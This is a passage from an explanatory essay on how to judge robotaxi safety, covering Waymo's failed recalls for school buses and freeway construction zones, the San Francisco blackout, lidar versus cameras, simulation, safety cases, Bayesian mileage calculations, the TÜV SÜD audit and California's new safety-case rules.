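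The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation of 2,895 cars to find out why and whether the recall had adequately addressed the problem. International Business Times reported that most of the incidents under investigation happened after the update.

That doesn't show the update made the cars worse. The update came early in the school year, and Waymo's fleet then grew for another year, so most encounters with school buses probably also came after it. A fair test would compare violations per stopped bus before and after the update, which Waymo should be able to calculate from its driving logs.

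In one Austin case, a Waymo stopped behind a school bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan and then drove past while the stop arms were still out. If the operator's advice caused the violation, the update may have fixed the fault Waymo had described without preventing bad advice from causing the same violation again. The danger to a child stepping off the bus would be the same, but engineers would need to fix a different problem.

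### Why a failed repair is worse than a fault

Even careful companies release software with faults, so finding one reveals little about the company. A failed repair reveals more, because the company knew what to look for, had examples to test against and had told its regulator that the problem was solved. Companies often defend themselves after an incident by saying that they have fixed the fault, and a failed repair makes that defence less credible for their other faults too.

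Suppose the engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that a company is good at repairing its software. She thinks a company that is good at repairs has an 80% chance of having released at least one serious fault, and a company that is bad at them has a 95% chance. Discovering a serious fault therefore lowers her estimate only from 80% to 77%. She also expects 10% of a good company's fixes to fail, compared with 50% of a bad company's. If the fix for this fault fails, her estimate drops to 40%.

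An expert judging a company by its recalls should count successful repairs as well as failures. Waymo's June 2026 recall was its sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Some earlier recalls were for low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles and for problems with towed vehicles, and Waymo has not recalled its cars for those faults again. The sixth concerned freeway construction zones, and that repair clearly failed.

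### The withdrawals from freeways

A Waymo drove into a closed construction zone in the Phoenix area on 11 April 2026, and there were five more incidents like it on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymos drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to recall documents reported by The Washington Times (2026). All 13 incidents happened on three days. Cars that share a software fault are all more likely to misread the same line of cones, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't make the next six drivers more likely to repeat it.

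*Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents and decided on a recall on 8 June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, and they gradually returned to freeways from late July.

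Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three Waymos drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

On 11 November, California's DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The company could not carry passengers or test on freeways without a driver, but it could still test with a specialist behind the wheel.

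The department's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, explained the decision in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. He said the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working, including the closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. He also cited a Waymo that appeared to try to get around Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic. Groveman stressed that these incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions imposed after the events of 18 May, so the failure of those measures was part of California's case for the ban.

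Waymo must now show the DMV that it has corrected the problem. According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with its cars entering closed lanes 24 times in seven months. Its point that the latest ones caused no injuries is stronger, though workers may have been lucky. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November it filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo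 had solved one problem before filing but was still working on a remedy for the other. For now, Waymo is addressing the closed-lane problem by keeping the cars off freeways.

The engineer can now count the repairs for the six faults Waymo had recalled its cars for by June. Two of the six are still open to argument. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the school-bus repair worked. And in May, two weeks after a recall for driving into floodwater, Waymo suspended service in four southern cities over extreme weather and cars entering flooded areas, as SFist (2026) reported. That may have been a failed repair or a sensible precaution while engineers finished one. Starting from 80%, with the same chances of failure as before, her belief that Waymo is good at repairs depends heavily on how she classifies these two:

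| Repairs she counts as failures, out of six | Her belief that Waymo is good at repairs |
|---|---|
| Construction zones | 94% |
| Construction zones and school buses | 63% |
| Construction zones, school buses and floods | 16% |

The 6 November update also failed, and counting it separately would lower all three percentages. They depend on failure rates she invented, but they show why NHTSA's school-bus inquiry could be more useful to her than another year of crash data.

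### A blackout and a child near a school

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and a third of the city lost its traffic signals. Waymo's cars treated dead signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing, sometimes several at one intersection. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dead signals, and Slotkin writes that none of the cars crashed and nobody was hurt.

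The crash rate was therefore unaffected, but the blackout revealed that the cars shared a bottleneck, the agents who answer their requests. Seventy agents who take half a minute per request can answer 140 requests a minute. If a thousand cars ask at once, the last one waits about seven minutes. Requests are spread out on an ordinary day, so no amount of ordinary driving would have shown the problem.

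Waymo's Trent Victor told Slotkin that such events are an "interpretation problem" rather than a performance problem, because the cars looked awkward but were objectively safe. That is fair for collisions, but a car that blocks an intersection in an emergency is performing badly even if it hits nothing.

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked SUV, that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the car reacted better than a person would have. But Waymo's comparison assumes that the human driver would have started at the same speed, and a careful driver might already have been going slower outside a school. Investigators can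 examine whether the car was going too fast before it braked, which an entry in an injury table would not show.

### Judging by incident or by rate

In an online exchange with a reader, Philip Koopman wrote that it would be years before anyone knew the net effect of robotaxis on safety at scale, and that until then people would compare each incident with what a human driver would have done. He conceded that this might not be the best method on purely utilitarian grounds, but concluded, "The comparison to humans is valid, but the net statistical approach is not."

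The reader, Kevin, supported the investigation of Waymo but asked whether cars that do worse in a few rare situations might be worth having if they greatly reduce deaths and injuries overall. Slotkin makes a similar case. He points out that about 115 Americans would have died in crashes involving human drivers on the day of the San Francisco blackout, if that was an average day, and that those deaths did not make the news. He argues that people forgive a human's mistake more readily than a machine's, even when the machine is safer.

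Koopman's view has been a good forecast. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. California also based its freeway ban on particular incidents, not a crash rate. In *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says robotaxis have "gotta be magnitudes safer" than people to win acceptance. Waymo has had about a nineteenth of the serious crashes expected of human drivers, which makes it more than one order of magnitude safer by that measure, but it is still struggling to win people over.

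Koopman's stronger claim, that the net statistical approach is invalid, is wrong for Waymo's injury crashes on city streets. Waymo had 841 fewer of these than expected from its human benchmark, and the reduction is still substantial without Waymo's adjustments. Judging by individual incidents misses this benefit, because a prevented crash leaves no footage and no identifiable victim. However, Koopman is right that Waymo's figures don't apply to other companies, and the data on deaths are still too sparse to show whether even Waymo reduces them.

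Judging robotaxis by individual incidents doesn't always count against them. Slotkin lists three Waymo crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Two are the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. In the third, a driver fleeing the police ran a red light and hit a Waymo, another car and two pedestrians. Comparing the Waymo with a careful human driver gives little reason to blame it. The same comparison counts much more against Waymo in the school bus incidents, because a careful driver waits for the stop arm to fold.

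The argument from injuries avoided has its own weakness. It is strongest when the choice is between the whole fleet and no fleet. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month. At the rates on its dashboard, its cars would have been in about 11 injury crashes a month, and human drivers in about 63 over the same distance. Stopping the fleet for a month would cause about 52 extra injury crashes if people drove all those miles themselves. But nearly half of Waymo's miles in California have no rider aboard, and nobody would need to replace those. Allowing for this reduces the figure to about 22.

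Stopping every Waymo car because some pass school buses illegally would do a lot of harm if it led to an extra twenty-two injury crashes a month. Regulators can still address the fault by restricting the cars only where it matters, as California did when it closed the freeways to Waymo and left the city streets open. Waymo's low injury rate comes mostly from surface streets, so we can't conclude from it that the freeway ban will lead to more deaths.

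Slotkin's own example of airbags supports this narrower response. Early airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed some people in low-speed crashes, mostly children and small adults. Regulators kept airbags in cars because they saved lives overall, and let manufacturers reduce the force because investigations of individual deaths had shown how the airbags killed people.

A single incident can still justify stopping a whole fleet if it shows that the company's reports can't be trusted. Regulators needed Cruise's own reports to count both the injuries it avoided and the harm it caused, so without reports they could trust, they could not have weighed one against the other.

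## Better components, demonstrations and simulation

Investigations and recalls usually concern failed parts or software, while companies prefer to talk about improvements, such as a sharper sensor, a faster chip or a more accurate perception model (the software that identifies what the sensors pick up). These improvements are mostly real, but one better part is weak evidence that the whole car is safe.

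### One part among ten

Suppose a car has ten parts, each of which works properly on 99.9% of drives, and a drive goes well only if all ten work. If the parts fail independently, the share of good drives is 0.999 to the tenth power, or 99.0%. Making one part perfect raises it to 99.1%, which reduces failures from about 10 drives in a thousand to about 9.

If the old part had worked on only 95% of drives, the same upgrade would have cut failures from about 59 in a thousand drives to 9. An outsider who reads about a new camera usually doesn't know whether the old one was the car's weakest part or one of its best.

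Real cars are more complicated because some parts back each other up. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes duplicate brake and steering controls and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. If each computer fails on one drive in a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail on one drive in a million.

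But the two computers may not fail independently, because a single bug or power fault could disable both. If one failure in ten has a shared cause like that, both computers fail on about one drive in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Making either computer more reliable then helps little unless the improvement also removes the shared cause.

### Rare situations and the march of nines

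A perception model's average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it handles unusual scenes. If one scene in 10,000 shows a pedestrian in blowing dust and the model gets every one of them wrong, those mistakes lower its average accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Its developer could raise the average from 99% to 99.9% by improving the model on ordinary scenes, and the car would still miss every pedestrian in blowing dust.

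In July 1995, Carnegie Mellon's minivan, NavLab 5, steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles (98%) from Pittsburgh to San Diego. According to the university's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), researchers had to take the wheel because of new asphalt without lane markings, low sun and shadows. Someone driving west every evening would have faced low sun more often, and so would have had to take over for a much larger share of the trip.

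Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls the job of removing such failures a "march of nines". He told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demonstration working 90% of the time has its first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes as much work as the one before. He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there.

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, is hard because the remaining failures are ten times rarer, so test cars must drive ten times as far to find one. The work per nine can stay constant only if the fleet or the engineers' tools improve to match.

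Karpathy's rule gives a rough timetable. A car that completes 90% of ten-mile trips without a serious mistake makes about one mistake every 100 miles. Patel's figure for human drivers is one every 400,000 miles, which is 4,000 times better, or 3.6 more nines. At Tesla's pace, that would take 6 to 9 years. Reaching one mistake every 56 million miles, the average distance between a human driver's fatal crashes, would take 10 to 14 years. Nobody has measured whether each nine takes the same amount of work, and Karpathy wasn't sure how many Tesla had gained, so these estimates are only illustrative.

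They do fit Karpathy's own experience. Around 2014 a friend at the company took him for a ride through Palo Alto in what became a Waymo. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix six years later, but in 2025 Karpathy still didn't consider self-driving finished, by which he means so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence.

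### Demonstrations and the forecasts of 2015 to 2017

Carnegie Mellon University reported that in 2015 a car equipped by the supplier Delphi drove itself for 99% of a trip of about 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York. NavLab had reached 98% twenty years earlier, but it only steered. Researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!*. The two percentages therefore don't show most of the progress made in those twenty years, or how much work remained.

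Image recognition was improving faster still. Between 2011 and 2015, the best error rate in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, fell from about 26% to under 4%. Most of the gain came from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples. Results like these, along with the cross-country drives, convinced many executives that driverless cars were a few years away.

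| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Pomerleau, co-developer of NavLab's steering software | July 2015 | Autonomous vehicles commercially available in "probably five or 10 years" | Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began robotaxi rides in June 2025, with a safety monitor aboard |
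| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | Mass-produced driverless taxis by 2021 | Ford set the date aside in 2017 and never launched them |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch of the controls by the end of 2017 | A private team did it in January 2026 |

Korosec (2016), in *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021*, reported Ford's forecast along with its investments in the technology. The company had put $75 million into Velodyne, a maker of laser sensors, invested in a mapping firm, bought one machine-vision company and licensed technology from another. It also planned to double its research lab in Palo Alto. The taxis would have no steering wheel or pedals.

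A year later Ford's new chief executive, Jim Hackett, was reviewing the plan, according to *Ford CEO Hackett Sets Aside 2021 Autonomous Vehicle Deadline* (Meyer, 2017). In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, which was developing the technology for them, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Hackett's successor, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off" (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*).

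Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver by then, so the necessary parts existed. Ford's date was about right for a small service run by the most advanced company, but badly wrong for Ford. Ford had bought good sensors and vision software, which did not show that it could turn them into a working taxi.

In *My Dated Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) observed that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after a successful demonstration. In January 2026 he reviewed twenty forecasts that executives had made by 2017. The deadlines for eighteen had passed, and he judged that none of those had come true. Brooks chose the forecasts himself and judged them strictly. He regards Waymo's service as somewhat less than Level 4 because the cars can call on remote staff, so a more generous judge might have passed a few.

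Musk's coast-to-coast drive eventually happened without Tesla's help. *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (Hurd, 2026) reports that the car's owner, Alex Roy, and two companions rode 3,081 miles, partly through snow, and never had to intervene. The drive was impressive, but by the zero-event formula it shows with 95% confidence only that the car needs an intervention less than about once every 1,000 miles. Roy's team had also tried with earlier versions of the software, and people tend to remember the successful attempt rather than those earlier ones.

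Long streaks by individual owners are even harder to interpret. David Moss, who sells lidar equipment, reported driving 20,000 miles in his Tesla without intervening, according to SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*. He used Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to keep watching the road. About 2.4 million American Teslas have this software. If a tenth of them each drove 20,000 miles and needed an intervention every 2,000 miles on average, about 11 would still complete the distance without one, and their owners would be the ones in the news. A random sample of owners would be far more informative than the longest streak.

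### The dispute over lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Almost every robotaxi company uses it alongside cameras and radar, but Tesla relies on cameras alone, and Musk called lidar "a fool's errand".

One objection to lidar was its price. In 2017 Waymo said it had cut the cost of one of its lidars by more than 90%, from about $75,000. The Chinese manufacturer Hesai now sells a model for $200, according to KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong*. Hesai's unit is built for ordinary consumer cars, so it isn't a direct replacement for Waymo's, but cost is a much weaker objection than it was. The fall in price is evidence about what companies can afford to install, but it doesn't directly show how much safer lidar makes a car.

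The safety argument for adding sensors depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. Low sun or dust can blind several cameras at once, so adding another camera may not help. Lidar provides its own light, so it works in complete darkness, and radar penetrates fog. *More On Robotaxis* (2026) quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, who accepts that cameras may be enough to roughly match a human driver, since people drive with their eyes. But he argues that weak sensing makes the "safety curve" flatten out too early for a car to become far safer than people. His examples include a Phoenix dust storm in which the camera showed almost nothing but lidar picked out a pedestrian by the road.

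Dolgov also says that Waymo's software combines data from all its sensors into a single picture, rather than using the sensors as backups for one another. A fault in that software can therefore still defeat all of them. Uber's car in Tempe had lidar and detected Elaine Herzberg early enough to stop, but its software did not brake in time.

Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors in July 2026 that the company's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents", a category Tesla defines itself. He presented this as support for using only cameras. Even if the claim means no serious crashes, a fleet with the same serious-crash rate as the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark would have a 92% chance of driving that far without one. By October Tesla's total had passed 3.3 million miles. If it still had no serious crashes, the chance of a fleet with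 the human rate matching that record would be about 49%.

On the other side, the journalist Fred Lambert wrote that the results so far "line up with the exact ceiling Dolgov described", since Waymo crashes much less than people do and Tesla's robotaxis seem to crash more. But the two companies differ in their software, maps, operating domains and years of driverless experience. Cruise used lidar too, and in San Francisco it crashed about four times as often per mile as Waymo. Waymo's record shows that a car with many sensors can be very safe on city streets, but not how much of that safety is due to lidar or whether a camera-only car could ever match it.

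Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's programme, thinks its approach will scale better, though he says the outcome is still open. Waymo could run a fairer test by training a camera-only version of its software as carefully as the full version, running both on the same recorded drives and publishing where the camera-only one fails. Unplugging the lidar wouldn't be a fair test, because the existing software has learned to depend on it.

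### What simulation adds

Simulation lets engineers test situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Waymo uses it in several ways, according to Webb and colleagues:

- **Reruns:** engineers run a new software version on recordings of past drives.
- **Takeovers:** when a test driver takes control, a simulator estimates what would have happened otherwise.
- **Emergencies:** the software faces thousands of situations that demand immediate braking or steering, some inspired by crash databases. Engineers compare its reactions with those of a simulated human driver.

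Recordings are limited because the other people in them can't react. Suppose a Waymo slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, and its test driver, seeing that the pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, takes over and speeds up again. If the simulated Waymo keeps slowing, the recorded car behind will drive through it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* explains that the simulator then has to replace the recorded driver with a model that brakes or swerves after a realistic delay. The delay Waymo chooses can determine whether the simulated cars collide.

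Waymo counted 18 actual contacts in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them driven in 2019 with a person at the wheel. It counted another 29 in simulations of what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, so more than half of the total depends on the simulator. Waymo sensibly ran these simulations with the software that was on the cars at the time. Its newer software had already been improved using lessons from the same events, so testing it on them would have made it look better than it was.

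The 47 contacts amount to 7.6 per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars later had 7.4 reported incidents per million miles in the data Teoh and colleagues used. The similar rates are encouraging, though some of the agreement may be luck, because the later driving covered more cities and used newer software.

The match is much worse for serious collisions. Eight of the 47 contacts set off an airbag or would have been expected to, a rate of 1.3 per million miles. Waymo's dashboard shows a rate of about 0.3 through June 2026. These totals don't show whether the software became about four times better at avoiding such crashes or the simulator overpredicted them.

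Engineers can test on a track whether a simulated car brakes like the real one, and they can compare a simulator's predicted minor collisions with actual ones within months. Confirming its predicted death rate is harder because that takes hundreds of millions of miles of real driving, which simulation was supposed to replace.

Simulating historical crashes partly gets around this. In 2021 Waymo published simulations of 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more impressive, because software that doesn't speed or run red lights, and can't be drunk, is unlikely to start such crashes anyway. Webb and colleagues had made a similar point the year before, writing that a car's safety can't be measured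 only against "drivers at their worst".

Old crashes also contain only the mistakes that people make, so they don't include a robotaxi dragging someone it has just run over, or hundreds of cars requesting help at once during a blackout. A simulator can run for ten billion miles without producing a situation that nobody thought to put into it. This makes simulated successes less useful than simulated failures, which engineers can try to reproduce on a test track.

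### When a better part should change someone's mind

A better component should change an expert's view when investigators have traced a known failure to that component and the fix has worked on the road. Tesla's glare problem meets only part of this standard.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Tesla's FSD software in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes it reviewed, glare or dust had impaired the cameras, and the software warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla had started to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021. The evidence points to a specific weakness in poor visibility, although a driver was supposed to be watching the road in every case.

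The evidence for a repair is much weaker. Tesla developed an update to the system that detects impaired cameras, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 it also announced a technique called "direct photon counting", which it said eliminated the problem with glare. Almost a year later NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent that July, asked Tesla to assess whether the technique would have helped in each crash. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Only the tests behind that document, not its title, could show whether radar would have prevented the crashes.

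An engineer might think there is a 50% chance that Tesla has fixed the glare problem. If she would expect an announcement like this 95% of the time when the fix worked and 80% of the time when it didn't, hearing it raises her estimate to 54%. Stronger evidence would come from driving records. If the cars used to have one glare-related crash per 10 million miles of driving into low sun, they would have about a 5% chance of driving 30 million such miles without one if the update had changed nothing. If she thinks a working fix would make that record 90% likely, seeing it raises her estimate from 54% to about 96%.

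Even then, she has learned only that the cars cope with glare. If glare caused a third of their serious crashes, the repair makes them much safer, but if it caused one in fifty, they are about as dangerous as before.

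## Safety cases and outside audits

A safety case is an argument that connects separate pieces of evidence, such as a repaired fault or a mileage record, to the claim that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants, and AI developers have begun writing them for language models. A sceptic with access to a safety case can see which step of the argument to dispute.

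### From the claim to the evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "these robotaxis are acceptably safe to carry passengers without a driver on Austin's city streets". Its writers divide that claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and keep dividing until a test, an inspection or a driving log can support each one. Because test reports alone don't make an argument, the writers also explain why the evidence supports each sub-claim.

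Suppose one sub-claim is that a car that meets a stopped school bus will wait until the stop arm folds. An invented safety case might support it like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What a sceptic should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its stop arm | It misses none in 3,000 recorded encounters | Do the recordings include rain and low sun? |
| The software waits until the arm folds | It waits in 500 track tests | Had engineers tuned the software on the same tests? |
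| Wrong advice from a remote agent can't make the car go | The car refuses 300 wrong instructions | Do real agents make the same mistakes? |
| The company notices any violation | Staff search the driving logs every week | Does the search find the violations that bus cameras record? |

If the car encounters 3,000 stopped buses without missing one, the zero-event formula gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. A fleet that meets 500 stopped buses a day could still miss one every other day, so the safety case must also include a limit on how many misses are acceptable.

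The third row is easy to forget. A company could have excellent evidence for the first two rows and still have cars that pass school buses, as a Waymo did after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Writing the argument down makes a missing row easier to notice, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

### UL 4600 and Waymo's release decisions

The best-known standard for these arguments is UL 4600, from Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research, a company that Philip Koopman co-founded. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, it covers vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 and lets companies choose their own technology and design process. It lists many hazards and pitfalls to consider but sets no maximum crash rate, so two companies could both follow it and have cars that differ greatly in safety.

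The top-level claim in Waymo's safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides that risk among the car's hardware, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. The criteria for driving behaviour take into account how badly a conflict could hurt someone and whether the Waymo car started it or was responding to another road user.

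Waymo (2025) later published the twelve criteria it uses to decide whether a release is ready. The company makes each decision for a particular version of the system, vehicle and operating domain. Executives from its safety, engineering and product teams sit on the board that resolves safety issues. The decision requires "careful safety and engineering judgment" as well as test results, according to the 2020 paper. After launch, Waymo compares its earlier assessment with what happens on the road (Future Transport News, *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles*).

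These documents describe Waymo's method but don't include the safety case itself. A Waymo spokesperson said in 2023 that companies usually share the case with regulators because it contains sensitive business information, according to thevergetoday. When a member of a safety engineers' mailing list asked whether Waymo had a public, externally verified safety case, Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*, replied that he didn't know. Outsiders can therefore check whether Waymo's method is sensible, but not how good the resulting safety case is.

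### Adding the argument to the miles

RAND's formula, which requires 275 million miles without a death, leaves out everything engineers know about how the car works. Engineers can include that knowledge by using Bayes' theorem, but they normally have to assign a prior probability to every possible death rate. Nobody can justify probabilities that detailed, and when deaths are rare, the invented details can determine the answer.

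*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way around this called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only what the engineering evidence can support, for example "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design target." The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the least confidence in the car.

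*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, by largely the same team, works through an example. Human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the company aims for a hundredth of that, and an assessor is 90% confident that its cars meet the target. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the target and the other 10% just above the human death rate. A car only slightly worse than human drivers is the hardest to tell apart from a good one, because a far more dangerous car would soon kill someone.

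If nobody dies, the miles needed are

n = ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (p − ε)

where θ is the confidence before road testing, c is the confidence wanted, p is the human death rate and ε is the target. With θ at 90% and c at 95%, the answer is 69 million miles. The odds rule gives the same result. A car at the target has a 99% chance of driving that far without a death, and a car just above the human rate has a 47% chance. The likelihood ratio is 2.1, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, or 95%.

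| Confidence in the engineering before road testing | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 20% | 401 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

With a strong safety case, an assessor therefore needs only a quarter of the miles that RAND's formula requires. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, driving them would take four months instead of 16. With a weak case, the assessor needs more miles than the formula requires. The comparison is rough, because RAND's 95% confidence level is not the probability that the cars are safe.

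The last row of the table is worrying because it shows that an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no test driving. A short road test also can't correct an assessor who started out overconfident. If the engineering justified only 50% confidence before the test, instead of 90%, the right figure after 69 million clean miles is 68%, not 95%. The argument is then about whether the initial 90% was justified, rather than about the miles.

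*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests estimating the chance that a system is free of safety faults from how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be free of them. Very few robotaxi systems have driven far enough to show whether they are. The researchers put more hope in a simple backup that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods, which they can't yet do for the machine-learning software that does most of the driving.

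One death raises the figure from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million by the ordinary method. The least favourable prior assumes that a successful car would kill someone only once in a million billion miles, so a death is nearly proof that the engineering failed. If a successful car is instead assumed to only just meet its target, the figure drops to about 500 million. The result is hard to use after a death because it depends so much on an assumption that can't be tested.

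The hundredfold target also doesn't fit Waymo's record. If its cars were involved in fatal crashes at a hundredth of the human rate, they would have had about a 1 in 900 chance of being in two or more over 271 million miles, and they were in at least two. No software can stop a speeding driver from hitting a line of stationary cars, so an assessor would have to choose a more modest target or count only the deaths the autonomous car causes.

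The method can also handle software updates, which are a problem for any mileage record. Suppose the old version drove 93 million miles without a death, and engineers are 99% confident that the new one is no worse. Under the researchers' formula, the new version needs no miles of its own. If the engineers are only 80% confident, it needs at least 160 million, however far the old version drove. They would need to be about 96% confident to skip the new miles, and thirty good updates in a row would not justify that much confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* goes further and questions whether data from old versions can support any claims about machine-learning software, because nobody can explain well enough how the models work.

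### What TÜV SÜD checked

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case and remote-assistance programmes. For the safety-case programme, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims and finding evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. For the remote-assistance programme, they examined training and working practices and watched operations for several days.

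TÜV SÜD concluded that both programmes followed guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group within SAE. It also found that the safety-case programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for safety cases.

All of this concerns procedure. Waymo's announcement mentions no tests of the cars and no check of whether the evidence for any particular claim was strong enough. An auditor can confirm that Waymo has a good process for deciding whether its cars stop for school buses without finding out whether the cars stop. Within weeks, Waymo had recalled its cars because they didn't always stay stopped for school buses, and a blackout had overwhelmed its remote agents with requests. TÜV SÜD could still have been right about everything it examined.

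Critics also had doubts about the guidance. In letters to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) complained that the consortium's document on remote assistance, which appears to be the one TÜV SÜD used, failed to identify the safety risks that such help could introduce. Waymo (2024) had said, when TÜV SÜD reviewed its programme for first responders, that it had spent years "informing industry best practices", and a company that helps to shape the guidance has an advantage in an audit against it.

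Koopman wanted continuing oversight rather than a single audit. According to techyes, he said in February 2026 that Waymo made many claims about rigorous practices but that "ongoing independent oversight" of what happened on the ground was missing. A month earlier, Henry Liu had told Zipper that he had still seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of autonomous vehicle safety and didn't have the raw data. Waymo disputed this and pointed to the crash and location data it publishes.

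Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples thinks a company whose cars crash less than people do would pass such an audit 95% of the time, and any other company would pass 70% of the time. A pass then raises her belief that the company's cars crash less than people do from 20% to 25%. The audit still has some value, because an audit of procedures might well have caught Uber's failure to check the in-car video before its test car killed Elaine Herzberg.

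### California's requirement

California now requires companies to make a safety case for their autonomous vehicles. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the case must show that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. Inside Global Tech, a law blog, reports that the case must cover at least 14 areas, and that the department will judge its substance and may bring in outside experts. The federal regulator, by contrast, has for years only encouraged companies to submit safety self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on.

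Some commenters objected that the requirement went further than UL 4600's definition of a safety case, but the DMV kept it. Before granting a deployment permit, the department must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, so officials must judge what counts as unreasonable. Companies must also submit new safety-case material when they make any of seven kinds of change, such as altering the level of automation or the days of operation.

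The DMV can refuse a permit, whereas TÜV SÜD had no power to stop Waymo from deploying. The DMV now wants proof before it lets Waymo back on the freeways, and that proof would be one part of a safety case.

### When the authors look only for support

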